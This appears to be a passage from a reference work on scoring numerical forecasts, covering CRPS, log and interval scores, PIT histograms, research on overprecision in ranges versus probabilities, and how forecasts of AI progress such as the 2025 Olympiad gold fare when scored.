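The score is easy to interpret because it separates width from misses. Almost all of the narrow forecaster's penalty comes from misses, and almost all of the wide forecaster's comes from width.

### Telling a narrow forecast from an off-centre one

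A bad average score doesn't show what was wrong with the forecasts, so statisticians use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result at or below the actual outcome. The outcome of 80.9 has a PIT value of 0.9% for the narrow forecaster and 54% for the wide one.

One PIT value means little, but if a forecaster's distributions are right, the values over many questions should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next tenth, and so on. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a histogram of PIT values that is high at both ends often means the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are off-centre.

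The benchmark example from the previous section gives these patterns:

| Stated distribution | Outcomes in lowest tenth | In middle fifth | In highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 60, standard deviation 10 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Too narrow: 60, standard deviation 5 | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Too wide: 60, standard deviation 20 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Centred too low: 55, standard deviation 10 | 4% | 18% | 22% |

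PIT values therefore distinguish the overprecise forecaster from the pessimist who expected 55, which the question "above 65?" couldn't do. Ten independent questions can be enough to reveal overprecision. At least five of the ten PIT values fall below 0.1 or above 0.9 about two-thirds of the time for the overprecise forecaster, but only 3% of the time for a calibrated one.

A histogram can also be high at both ends because the forecaster's distributions are centred in the wrong place. Suppose a forecaster states the correct standard deviation of 10, but sets the centre ten points too high on half the questions and ten points too low on the other half. About 20% of outcomes then fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, and about 20% in the highest tenth. This reference still counts that as overprecision, because a forecaster whose centres are so unreliable should have stated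 wider distributions. But the remedy might be to find out why the centres are wrong.

An even histogram doesn't prove that forecasts are good either. Gneiting and colleagues describe an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's too low, and the third's too wide. The errors cancel so well that the share of PIT values below any level is within about 0.3 percentage points of what it should be. A forecaster can also produce an even histogram by giving the same broad distribution every time, based on the long-run record.

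Scoring rules can separate these forecasters. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, the ideal forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.56, Hamill's forecaster had 0.61 and the one who always gave the long-run record had 0.78. The log score ranked them in the same order. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the calibrated forecaster with the narrowest distributions, and using a proper score to rank forecasters. PIT values are better for diagnosing what is wrong with a forecaster's distributions.

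### Should a near miss earn credit?

Bracher and colleagues give an example in which the weighted interval score and the log score rank two forecasts differently. One forecast of the number of hospital beds needed has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other has an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual number is 190, far above both averages.

| Forecast | Log score (higher is better) | WIS (lower is better) |
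|---|---|---|
| Average 60, standard deviation 31 | −9.37 | 103.9 |
| Average 80, standard deviation 27 | −9.69 | 87.8 |

The forecast of 60 gets the better log score because its curve was wider and gave slightly more probability to the actual outcome, 190. The forecast of 80 gets the better WIS, and the better CRPS, because most of its probability was closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues argue that the forecast of 80 was more useful to a hospital. A planner who prepared for the level with only a 5% chance of being exceeded would have had 128 beds using that forecast, instead of 118 using the forecast of 60.

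Statisticians call the log score local because it depends only on the probability density the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they place near the true value. He also proved that, under some technical conditions, the log score is essentially the only local proper score. Gneiting and Raftery call his argument debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have long preferred scores that give credit for probability placed close to the outcome. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, CRPS is the most popular score in meteorology for quantities such as temperature.

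*Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (Constantinou and Fenton, 2011) recommends the ranked probability score for football forecasts. This score is the equivalent of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for a few ordered outcomes. A draw lies between a home win and an away win, so the score adds the Brier scores for two questions, "will it be a home win?" and "will it be a home win or a draw?".

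| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | Ranked probability score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 33% | 10% | 0.195 | 0.304 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.240 |

They preferred forecast A because it put more probability on outcomes close to a home win. A also scores slightly better than B under the ranked probability score, but B scores better under both the log score and the Brier score for the three outcomes.

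Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes this reasoning. A single result can't show which forecast was better, since that depends on the true chances. If the home team were certain to win, B would be the better forecast, yet A would still get the better ranked probability score, because the score gives credit for probability placed on a draw, which couldn't happen. Constantinou and Fenton had also argued that A was more useful to a gambler betting against an away win. Wheatcroft replies that such a gambler should separately score the forecasts on the yes-or-no question of whether the away team wins.

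He then tested how quickly each score identifies a forecaster who knows the true chances. He based those chances on bookmakers' odds for 39,343 real matches and compared this forecaster with a rival whose probabilities were wrong by varying amounts. The log score identified the better forecaster most often, whether the rival's errors were small or large. When they were small, the Brier score came second and the ranked probability score third.

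Another football example suggests why. Two forecasts both give a home win 60%, but one gives a draw 25% and an away win 15%, and the other reverses those two figures. A home win is equally likely under both, so it is no evidence for one over the other, and the log score rates them equally. The ranked probability score favours the forecast with more probability on a draw by 0.04 each time the home team wins, whichever forecast is right. This adds noise, so it takes longer to identify the better forecaster.

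For bell curves, CRPS is only modestly worse than the log score at detecting overconfidence. In the benchmark example, by the same test of two standard errors, it takes about 32 questions with CRPS and 28 with the log score to detect the overconfidence of a forecaster who states a standard deviation of 5. For a forecaster who states 8, it takes about 230 and 190. Yes-or-no questions needed several times as many, so asking for a quantity instead of a yes or no matters much more than which of the two scores is used.

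Some simpler ways to reward near misses are improper, meaning they give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Bracher and colleagues describe one that was easy to explain. Until 2019, FluSight, a flu-forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave forecasters credit for the probability they placed within a set distance of the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery tested a similar score on 16,015 weather records, counting the probability within one millibar of the actual air pressure. Forecasts with almost no uncertainty scored best.

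### How much each score punishes overconfidence

The same weather records show how far proper scores can differ. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs agreed too closely. The typical error was 3.30 millibars, while the typical spread among the runs was 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of runs into a bell curve and looked for the multiple of its standard deviation that gave the best average score.

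| Score | Best multiplier |
|---|---|
| Interval score, 50% range | 1.56 |
| CRPS | 1.62 |
| Interval score, 90% range | 1.72 |
| Log score | 2.41 |
| Height of the curve, without the logarithm (improper) | 0.05 |

Wider distributions would have scored better under every proper score. The best width was largest under the log score because on some days the five runs happened to agree almost exactly, and the log score's penalty for a miss from a very narrow curve is so large that a few such days dominate the average. Under the improper score, the forecasters would have scored best by narrowing their distributions almost to a point.

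The difference also appears in the expected penalties when the true standard deviation is 10 and the centre is right.

| Stated standard deviation | Expected CRPS penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

Under the log score, the penalty for stating half the true standard deviation is about two and a half times the penalty for stating double. Under CRPS, the penalty for stating half is only half the penalty for stating double. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, showed more generally that the log score favors errors towards more uncertainty.

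The log score penalises large misses more heavily than CRPS does. CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance between the outcome and the centre of the curve, while the log penalty for a bell curve grows with the square of that distance. If the best SWE-bench Verified score had been 70 instead of 80.9, the gap in CRPS between the narrow and wide forecasters would have grown from 3.1 to 10.3, and the gap in log score from 1.6 to 16.3. An organiser who most wants to expose overconfidence would choose the log score, but one bad miss can then decide a contest, even if a typing error or a misread question caused it.

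### What happens when the scale changes

CRPS depends on the scale used to measure the quantity. Suppose the quantity is the length of the longest task that an AI system can complete, and the outcome is 100 minutes. One forecaster gave the single number 50, and another gave 160. Measured in minutes, the first was off by 50 and the second by 60, so the first has the better CRPS. Measured in doublings, the first was off by 1 and the second by 0.68, so the second has the better CRPS.

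Changing the scale changes how much weight CRPS gives to each threshold. On a scale of minutes, the thresholds between 100 and 160 count for more than those between 50 and 100, because they span more minutes, but on a scale of doublings they count for less. Gneiting and Raftery show that organisers can weight the thresholds however they like and still have a proper score, so they can emphasise the thresholds that matter most. A yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score is the extreme case, where a single threshold has all the weight.

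Differences in log score don't have this problem. Stretching or squeezing the scale multiplies the height of every forecaster's curve at the outcome by the same factor, which adds the same amount to every log score. If the SWE-bench Verified scores were fractions instead of percentages, the log scores of −4.8 and −3.2 would become −0.2 and 1.4, and the gap would still be 1.6. The CRPS figures would shrink by a factor of 100, to 0.054 and 0.024.

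The units of CRPS matter most when organisers average scores over questions with different units. In a contest with one question about a benchmark percentage and one about AI companies' revenue in millions of dollars, the revenue question would almost entirely determine the average. Dividing each question's score by its own constant, fixed in advance, solves the problem and keeps the score proper. Dividing by the score of a reference forecast on the same questions is common, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper. For yes-or-no forecasts, Murphy showed that this incentive to misreport shrinks as the number of independent questions grows.

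### What tournaments and benchmarks use

Metaculus uses the log score for quantities as well as for yes-or-no questions. On a numerical question, its Baseline score is 50 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual outcome and the height of a flat curve over the question's range. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range therefore scores 0. If the SWE-bench Verified question had a range from 0 to 100, the narrow forecaster would score about −10 and the wide forecaster about 69. On the yes-or-no question "above 80?", the narrow forecaster would score about 99 and the wide forecaster about 0.

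Metaculus limits how much an overconfident curve can lower a forecaster's score. It adds a small amount of probability, with a height of 0.01, across the whole range, so the worst possible Baseline score on a numerical question is −230, compared with −897 on a yes-or-no question. Once the outcome falls where the curve has only this added probability, a larger miss doesn't lower the score further. Metaculus also rejects curves higher than about 35, a limit that a bell curve can't reach unless its standard deviation is about 1% of the range.

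If the outcome falls outside a question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction of whether the result would be beyond that end. An outcome just past the end therefore gets the same score as one far past it, so the margin is lost when the result is most surprising. Question writers can avoid this by setting wide ranges.

Tournament rankings use the Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. The Peer score depends only on these differences, so it would be the same if the question used another scale.

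In its tournament for AI forecasting bots in the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus turned numerical questions into yes-or-no questions. For example, it asked whether US GDP growth would be above 2% and whether it would be above 4%, instead of asking what growth would be. The organisers wanted to test the bots' reasoning, not their ability to use the site's complicated software for submitting probability curves. They planned to add numerical questions once they had simplified the software.

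The organisers recognised that two thresholds on one quantity don't count as two independent questions. They proposed to weight each question in a group of N by

log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1)

which gives each of three related questions a weight of 0.5, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. The formula is a rule of thumb and takes no account of where the thresholds are. Two thresholds close together would add less information than two on either side of the expected result, but would get the same weight. Metaculus's later bot tournaments, which are now part of a project called FutureEval, mix yes-or-no, numerical and multiple-choice questions.

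ForecastBench still uses only yes-or-no questions in 2026, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in pointing out the limits of a benchmark that compares them with AI, but the observation is correct. Good Judgment also says that most of its clients' questions need a distribution instead of a single probability. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, adopted the Brier Index, on which always guessing 50-50 scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The published figures fit the formula 1 − √(Brier score). For example, the superforecasters' Brier score of about 0.039 on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites becomes 80.3%. The new scale is easier to read, but it doesn't change any rankings or add information about the width of forecasters'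 distributions. For the half of the questions that come from data series, the organisers already have the numbers to score distributions if forecasters submitted them.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, instead asked each team for a median and 11 ranges, meant to contain the true number with probabilities from 10% to 98%. Early in the pandemic, nobody could sensibly divide the possible numbers of deaths into fixed bins in advance. The log score also can't be calculated from only a median and the ends of the ranges, so Bracher and colleagues set out the weighted interval score for the Hub's format. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls this score the de facto standard in the field. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same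 11 ranges as the Hub.

*EpiFlow* also describes how researchers have compared the Hub's forecasting models. They calculate the ratio of average scores for each pair of models, then take a kind of average of each model's ratios. This puts the models on a common scale, though Gneiting and Raftery's warning gives reason to doubt that this sort of relative score is proper.

Business forecasters also score quantiles. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged the pinball scores for every percentile from the 1st to the 99th, which Bracher and colleagues point out is half the weighted interval score. Contestants in the 2020 M5 competition forecast nine quantiles for each series of Walmart sales. The organisers divided each series' pinball score by the typical day-to-day change in its past sales, so that the best-selling products wouldn't dominate the average just because they sold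 more units. They then gave more weight to products that brought in more money. Both adjustments depended only on sales from before the contest period, so contestants couldn't influence them and still got the best expected score by reporting honest quantiles.

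## Does asking for a range expose more overconfidence than asking for a probability?

Yes, and in experiments the difference is large. People who look almost calibrated when they judge the chance of a stated event usually look badly overconfident when they have to produce a range. Part of the difference is overprecision that probability questions miss, and part comes from how people respond to requests for a range. CRPS and the interval score, covered in the previous section, are calculated from the curve or range a forecaster submits, so they can penalise a forecaster for submitting one that is narrower than what they believe.

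### One set of beliefs, two answers

Suppose you want a banker's view of next year's interest rate. You could ask for a range that the banker is 90% sure will contain the rate, or name a range and ask how likely the rate is to fall inside it. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses this example to explain that both questions draw on the same beliefs, so the answers should agree.

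Experiments by Klayman and colleagues and by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, published in 1999, found that people's overconfidence depends on how they are asked to express their uncertainty. Hansson and colleagues summarise this research as showing almost no overconfidence when people pick one of two answers and say how sure they are, slightly more when they give the probability that a statement is true, and extreme overconfidence when they produce ranges. Ranges that people call 100% certain often contain the truth only about 40% of the time.

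A weakness of the earlier comparisons was that the probability questions asked about one side of a distribution, such as whether Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, while a range has two sides. Hansson and colleagues removed this difference in an experiment with 40 undergraduates. Twenty produced ranges for the populations of countries drawn at random from a list of 188, with 40 ranges each at 50%, 75% and 100% certainty. The other twenty judged the probability that each of those ranges contained the true figure.

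The students who judged ranges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points on average, significantly less than those who produced ranges. When the judges then produced their own ranges for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the other group had been. Their knowledge of the countries had not changed, so the format must have made the difference.

### What three examples can do

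Hansson and colleagues explain the result with the naive sampling model. In this model, someone who doesn't know Burma's population thinks of a few Asian countries whose populations they know, and treats those few as if they showed the full spread of possibilities.

Suppose three countries come to mind. Asked for a 100% range, the person gives the smallest and largest of the three populations. Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four countries, and it falls inside the range only if it ranks second or third. The range therefore contains the truth half the time. With n examples, the chance is

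(n − 1)/(n + 1)

so a 100% range would need 19 examples to be right even 90% of the time. In Hansson and colleagues' simulation with real population figures, three examples also gave a hit rate of about half.

Suppose someone else judges how likely that range is to contain Burma's population. They think of three examples of their own and count how many fall inside. On average half of them do, so the average stated probability is about 50%, which is right. Both people know equally little, but the first is overconfident by 50 points and the second by almost nothing.

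The same model also applies to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the population is above some threshold. The person's answer is the share of the three examples above it. If the true chances vary evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, the results are as follows.

| Examples above the threshold | Stated probability of yes | How often the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% |
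| 1 | 33% | 40% |
| 0 | 0% | 20% |

The average stated probability of a yes equals the share of yeses, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the overconfidence. A calibration table does, because the person is on average 83% sure of the favoured answer and right 70% of the time. That gap is 13 points, compared with 50 for the range. If people think this way, yes-or-no questions hide most of the overconfidence, and the rest shows up mainly in forecasts made with complete certainty.

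Judging a range helps only if the judge has different examples in mind from the person who produced it. If the judge thinks of the same three countries, all three fall inside the range and the judge will also say 100%. Hansson and colleagues suggest that such overlap could explain why the judges in their experiment were still overconfident by 10 points, when the model predicted almost zero. Forecasters who all rely on the same few precedents would gain little from checking one another's ranges.

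### When a range is narrower than the belief behind it

The naive sampling model assumes that people report their beliefs honestly but know too little. Other research suggests that people sometimes state narrower ranges than their beliefs support.

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Developers asked for 90% ranges gave no wider ranges than developers asked for 75% or 50% ranges. If people give the same ranges whatever certainty they are asked for, and those ranges contain the truth half the time, they will look 40 points overconfident on 90% questions and calibrated on 50% questions. Students studied by Hansson and colleagues did widen their ranges when asked for more certainty, so not everyone does this.

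People may also give narrow ranges because listeners usually want an informative answer as well as a correct one. Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2003), in *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence*, attribute narrow ranges to "a deep aversion to setting broad confidence intervals". They paid people for accuracy and had them estimate how often their ranges would contain the truth, instead of relying on the certainty level in the instructions. Together these changes reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%, which would shrink a 50-point gap to about 17.5 points.

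An experiment in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that the width of a range measures belief. American football fans predicted how many points a team would score, and some of them gave a 90% range. The fans then chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet that paid 40 cents if their prediction was close enough. The decision to bet had a correlation of 0.28 with their confidence ratings and stated probabilities, but −0.05 with the width of their ranges, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who gave narrow ranges were hardly more willing to bet.

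### Splitting the scale into bins

Instead of asking for a range, organisers can divide the scale into bins and ask for the probability of each one. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) calls this method Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. The researchers tested it by asking people to forecast a city's high temperature one month ahead. From each person's bin probabilities, they calculated the range that held 90% of the probability and compared it with 90% ranges that people stated directly.

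| Experiment | Method | Ranges containing the true temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 103 people | Stated range | 74% |
| Pittsburgh, 103 people | Low and high ends asked for separately | 74% |
| Pittsburgh, 103 people | Bins | 88% |
| Washington, 24 people | Stated range | 29% |
| Washington, 92 people | Bins | 74% |

The bins produced wider ranges, but those ranges were no better centred. In Pittsburgh, the average width was 32°F with bins and 24°F for stated ranges, while the midpoints were about equally far from the true values.

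The sample sizes make this evidence look stronger than it is. The temperatures people forecast all turned out to be between 67°F and 73°F in the Pittsburgh experiment, and between 31°F and 40°F in the Washington one. Each experiment collected many forecasts for a few similar days, so an unusual month could have changed every hit rate at once. The layout also affected the answers in Washington, where the widths of the calculated ranges depended on how finely Haran and colleagues had divided the scale.

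Hu and Simmons raise a more serious objection, that a person who sees a row of bins may feel obliged to put some probability in most of them, even ones they think are impossible. The calculated range would then be wider even though the person was no less sure. To avoid this problem, they measured everyone's confidence the same way, whether or not people had filled in bins. They ran ten preregistered studies about sports results and other people's preferences, and expected bins to reduce overconfidence. Filling in bins sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident in their original guess. Hu and Simmons think allocating probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

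*Elicitations of Confidence* (Campbell, 2024) also found that people were more confident on average across seven studies, especially on hard questions, when they gave probabilities for every answer than when they chose one answer and rated their confidence in it. In three of the four preregistered studies, though, the difference came from people who chose an answer and then said they were less than 50% sure of it, which makes no sense if there are only two answers. Without those responses the difference disappeared. So Campbell's result may reflect confused answers in the two-step format, and doesn't show that bins make people overconfident.

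Other remedies have had modest or temporary effects. According to Haran and colleagues, Soll and Klayman (2004) reduced overprecision slightly by asking for the low and high ends of a range separately, but this method did not improve the hit rate in Pittsburgh. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) had people judge the probability of a range, then adjusted its width until their probability matched the target. The final ranges were less overprecise than ranges people produced directly, but the same people went back to giving narrow ranges when the format changed.

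Haran and colleagues reported that practice with bins carried over to later range questions, but Hu and Simmons could not replicate the effect in what they considered a cleaner test. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), people gave 90% ranges, then reconsidered and gave new ones. The first ranges contained the true answer 30% to 34% of the time and the new ones 31% to 35%, whether or not the instructions included a strategy such as considering why the first estimate might be wrong.

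### Two forecasting records compared

Laboratory questions about populations and temperatures are unlike the work of people who forecast regularly, but two large records of real forecasts seem to show the same contrast between formats. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the superforecasters, leaving out the superforecasters' own forecasts. In 2024, Campbell and Moore analysed the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists forecast American growth and inflation. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports their main results.

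| | Good Judgment Project | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 494,552 | 16,559 |
| Subject | World events | American economy |
| Average confidence | 65.4% | 53% |
| Correct | 63.3% | 23% |
| Correct when 100% sure | 84% | About two-thirds |

About two-thirds of the Good Judgment Project's 344 questions were binary, and the rest offered several outcomes or depended on a condition. Its forecasters were overconfident by 2 points, compared with 30 for the economists. Yes-or-no questions may have hidden the Good Judgment forecasters' overprecision, but this difference alone does not establish that.

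But the economists don't produce ranges either. In the survey, they assign a probability to each of several bins, such as inflation of 0% to 1% or 1% to 2%, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Their overconfidence therefore can't come from a reluctance to state wide ranges, and spreading probability over bins didn't eliminate it.

The two records also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the format:

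- **Horizon.** The average Good Judgment question was open for 114 days, and forecasters could update their answers until it closed. The economists forecast growth and inflation for whole calendar years. Liberty Street Economics found that their stated uncertainty held up at short horizons but not beyond one year.
- **Training and teamwork.** Moore and colleagues assigned people at random to an hour of training, a team, both or neither. Overconfidence was 4.3 points for untrained people working alone and 0.7 points for trained teams. Training and teams therefore reduce overconfidence, but their absence could account for only a few of the economists' 30 points.
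- **Feedback.** The Good Judgment forecasters saw their Brier scores on a public leaderboard. The economists also learn how their forecasts turned out, so they don't lack feedback altogether. Nor did feedback clearly help in the Good Judgment Project, where people with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one.
- **Choice of questions.** The tournament's sponsor avoided events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Moore and colleagues argue that hard questions like these leave more room for overconfidence. They also tend to put thresholds near the centre of people's beliefs, where a yes-or-no question reveals little about width.

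A rough calculation shows how much overconfidence yes-or-no questions might hide. Suppose the economists' 53% is the average probability on the bin they thought likeliest, and that their beliefs follow bell curves centred on that bin. A curve with 53% of its area in one bin has a standard deviation of about 0.7 bin widths. The real errors must have a standard deviation of about 1.7 bin widths for the outcome to land in that bin only 23% of the time. Under these assumptions, the economists' curves were too narrow by a factor of about 2.5.

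Someone with curves that narrow would be right about 75% of the time when they said 95% on yes-or-no questions. When the Good Judgment forecasters said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. Yes-or-no questions could be hiding some overprecision among them, but not as much as the economists showed, at least on questions with an underlying quantity. Most of the difference between the two records must come from who the forecasters were, what they were forecasting and how far ahead they were forecasting.

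Good Judgment forecasters were still overconfident when they claimed certainty, as the naive sampling model predicts. They were 100% sure in 7.8% of cases and wrong in 16% of those. Forecasts above 95% were generally no more accurate than forecasts between 86% and 95%, and they did worst when made early in a question's life. The 2-point average gap is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a forecaster who claims to be certain.

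Other evidence suggests that the economists' overconfidence is not just a product of the survey form. Broer and Kohlhas found in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much when new information arrives. This evidence comes from how the forecasts change, not from stated ranges or probabilities. Forecasters' overconfidence in their own information could explain the excessive revisions, but so could strategic misreporting. Optimism doesn't seem to be the cause, because Campbell and Moore found little optimistic bias, according to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024).

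But the bins are an imperfect record of what the economists think. Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, points out that the probabilities they assign aren't always consistent with their single-number forecasts of the same quantity.

Asking people for ranges therefore exaggerates their overprecision but doesn't create all of it. In Cesarini and colleagues' experiment, payments and a different question removed about two-thirds of the overprecision. But people are also too sure when they assign probabilities to bins, and in Soll and colleagues' experiments whole probability distributions were too narrow. Scoring stated ranges is likely to make even thoughtful forecasters look worse than they are, while scoring only yes-or-no answers is likely to make them look better than they are.

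### Which format identifies good forecasters

A format that exaggerates overconfidence could still be better at showing who forecasts well. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, with 1,147 people recruited online who forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. They gave a probability for each of five bins in one format and five quantiles, from 5% to 95%, in the other.

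| | Bins | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of variation in accuracy explained by accuracy in the three surveys between them | 17% | 66% |
| Consistency of accuracy across six questions (1 is perfect) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

Consistency averages about 0.36 for bins and 0.67 for quantiles. By the standard formula relating a test's length to its reliability, about 21 bin questions would be as reliable as six quantile questions.

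A simulation by Zhu and colleagues suggests why. When the outcome is close to what most people expected, good and mediocre forecasters get similar scores for their bins. When the outcome is surprising, only poor forecasters who happened to put extreme probabilities on the right bin can get a perfect score. Even with five bins, luck can reward overconfidence as it can on a yes-or-no question.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* didn't test yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't show how much less reliable they would be. Part of the advantage of quantiles may also come from confusion about the form rather than forecasting ability. Some participants gave quantiles in an impossible order, such as a 75% value below the 50% value, and the preprint reports more errors and signs of confusion with quantiles than with bins. People who misunderstand a form may do so every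 time, which would make their scores consistently bad and raise the measured reliability. Organisers could check this by rejecting impossible answers as people enter them and seeing whether the advantage persists.

It is also uncertain whether a person who is overprecise in one format will be overprecise in another. Li (2024) found that different measures of precision correlate less than they should, so a person's record of narrow ranges is weak evidence that their yes-or-no probabilities are too extreme.

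### Language models

The experiments on people don't show how language models would respond to the same change of format. A model may have no aversion to giving a wide range, or it may have picked up that aversion from human writing. ForecastBench provides no evidence on this, and neither does the experiment that trained models on different scoring rules, because both used only yes-or-no questions.

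*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) sets up a direct comparison in which people and models each give a full distribution. It measures certainty by the distribution's average distance from its centre (the mean absolute deviation) and compares this with that of the true distribution. The public listing, which closed to other researchers' predictions on 5 June 2026, describes this design but gives no results.

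Moore's design measures overprecision directly, but it doesn't compare formats. To do that, researchers would need to ask the same model about the same quantity using yes-or-no questions at several thresholds, a 90% range and a set of quantiles. They could then compare the distribution implied by the yes-or-no answers with the stated range and with the outcome. Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasting bots already mix yes-or-no and numerical questions, but using different questions in each format would leave the same problem as in the two human records, where the subject changed along with the format.

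## What do forecasts about AI look like when scored on the quantity?

Most people who forecast AI progress between 2022 and 2025 underestimated it. A few groups overestimated progress on particular benchmarks, and one large survey was close on most of its benchmarks. Scoring the quantity makes these errors easy to see. It is harder to tell whether the forecasters were also overconfident, because few published records include how wide individual forecasts were.

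### A gold medal with no points to spare

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and about technologies such as AI. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute.

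In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Scored as a yes-or-no question about gold by the end of 2025, the superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' has 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get.

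Both systems solved the same five of the contest's six problems, which Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) calls "just enough for a gold medal". Each problem is worth seven points, so five full solutions make 35 points out of 42, exactly the cut-off. If each system had lost a single point, the question would have resolved no, and the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both nearly perfect.

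The choice of problems also mattered. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but Epoch AI points out that the 2025 contest had only one, which was so hard that neither system solved it. With the usual mix, both systems might have solved only four problems. The gold cut-off tends to fall in harder years, though, because the organisers give gold to roughly one contestant in twelve.

The same result looks much less fragile when measured in years. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored full marks on that year's Olympiad, so losing a point in 2025 would have delayed the gold medal by about a year.

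A bell curve gives a rough idea of how little that delay would have changed a score on the date. A 2.3% chance of gold by the end of 2025 puts that date 2.0 standard deviations before the centre of the superforecasters' curve. If the standard deviation was five years for both groups, the superforecasters expected gold around the end of 2035. The end of 2025 was 1.4 standard deviations before the centre of the experts' curve, so they expected gold in late 2032.

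| | Gold in 2025 | Gold in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' probability of gold by then | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Experts' probability of gold by then | 8.6% | 12% |
| Superforecasters' Brier score on "by the end of 2025?" | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Experts' Brier score on "by the end of 2025?" | 0.84 | 0.007 |

The superforecasters would have been badly wrong on the date even if the systems had scored a point lower. They were also badly wrong on the yes-or-no question, but only because neither system did.

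The result also bears on a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* puts Christiano's probability of gold by 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. A yes favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. If Christiano had said exactly 8% and Yudkowsky exactly 16%, a no would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to one. A yes that both forecasters thought unlikely can therefore be much stronger evidence for one over the other than a no that both expected.

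The date would also have been later if the definition of success had required a public release. OpenAI's system was an experimental model, and Willison quotes a company researcher as saying that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

### Too slow on AI and too fast on clean energy

When the institute scored the forecasts, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Three of them concerned benchmarks for language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts).

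| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the percentages are the chances of a result at least this good, progress was faster than both groups' median forecasts on all four questions. Three of the four results were still within the experts' central 80% range, which leaves 10% of the probability at each end, but only QuALITY was within the superforecasters' range.

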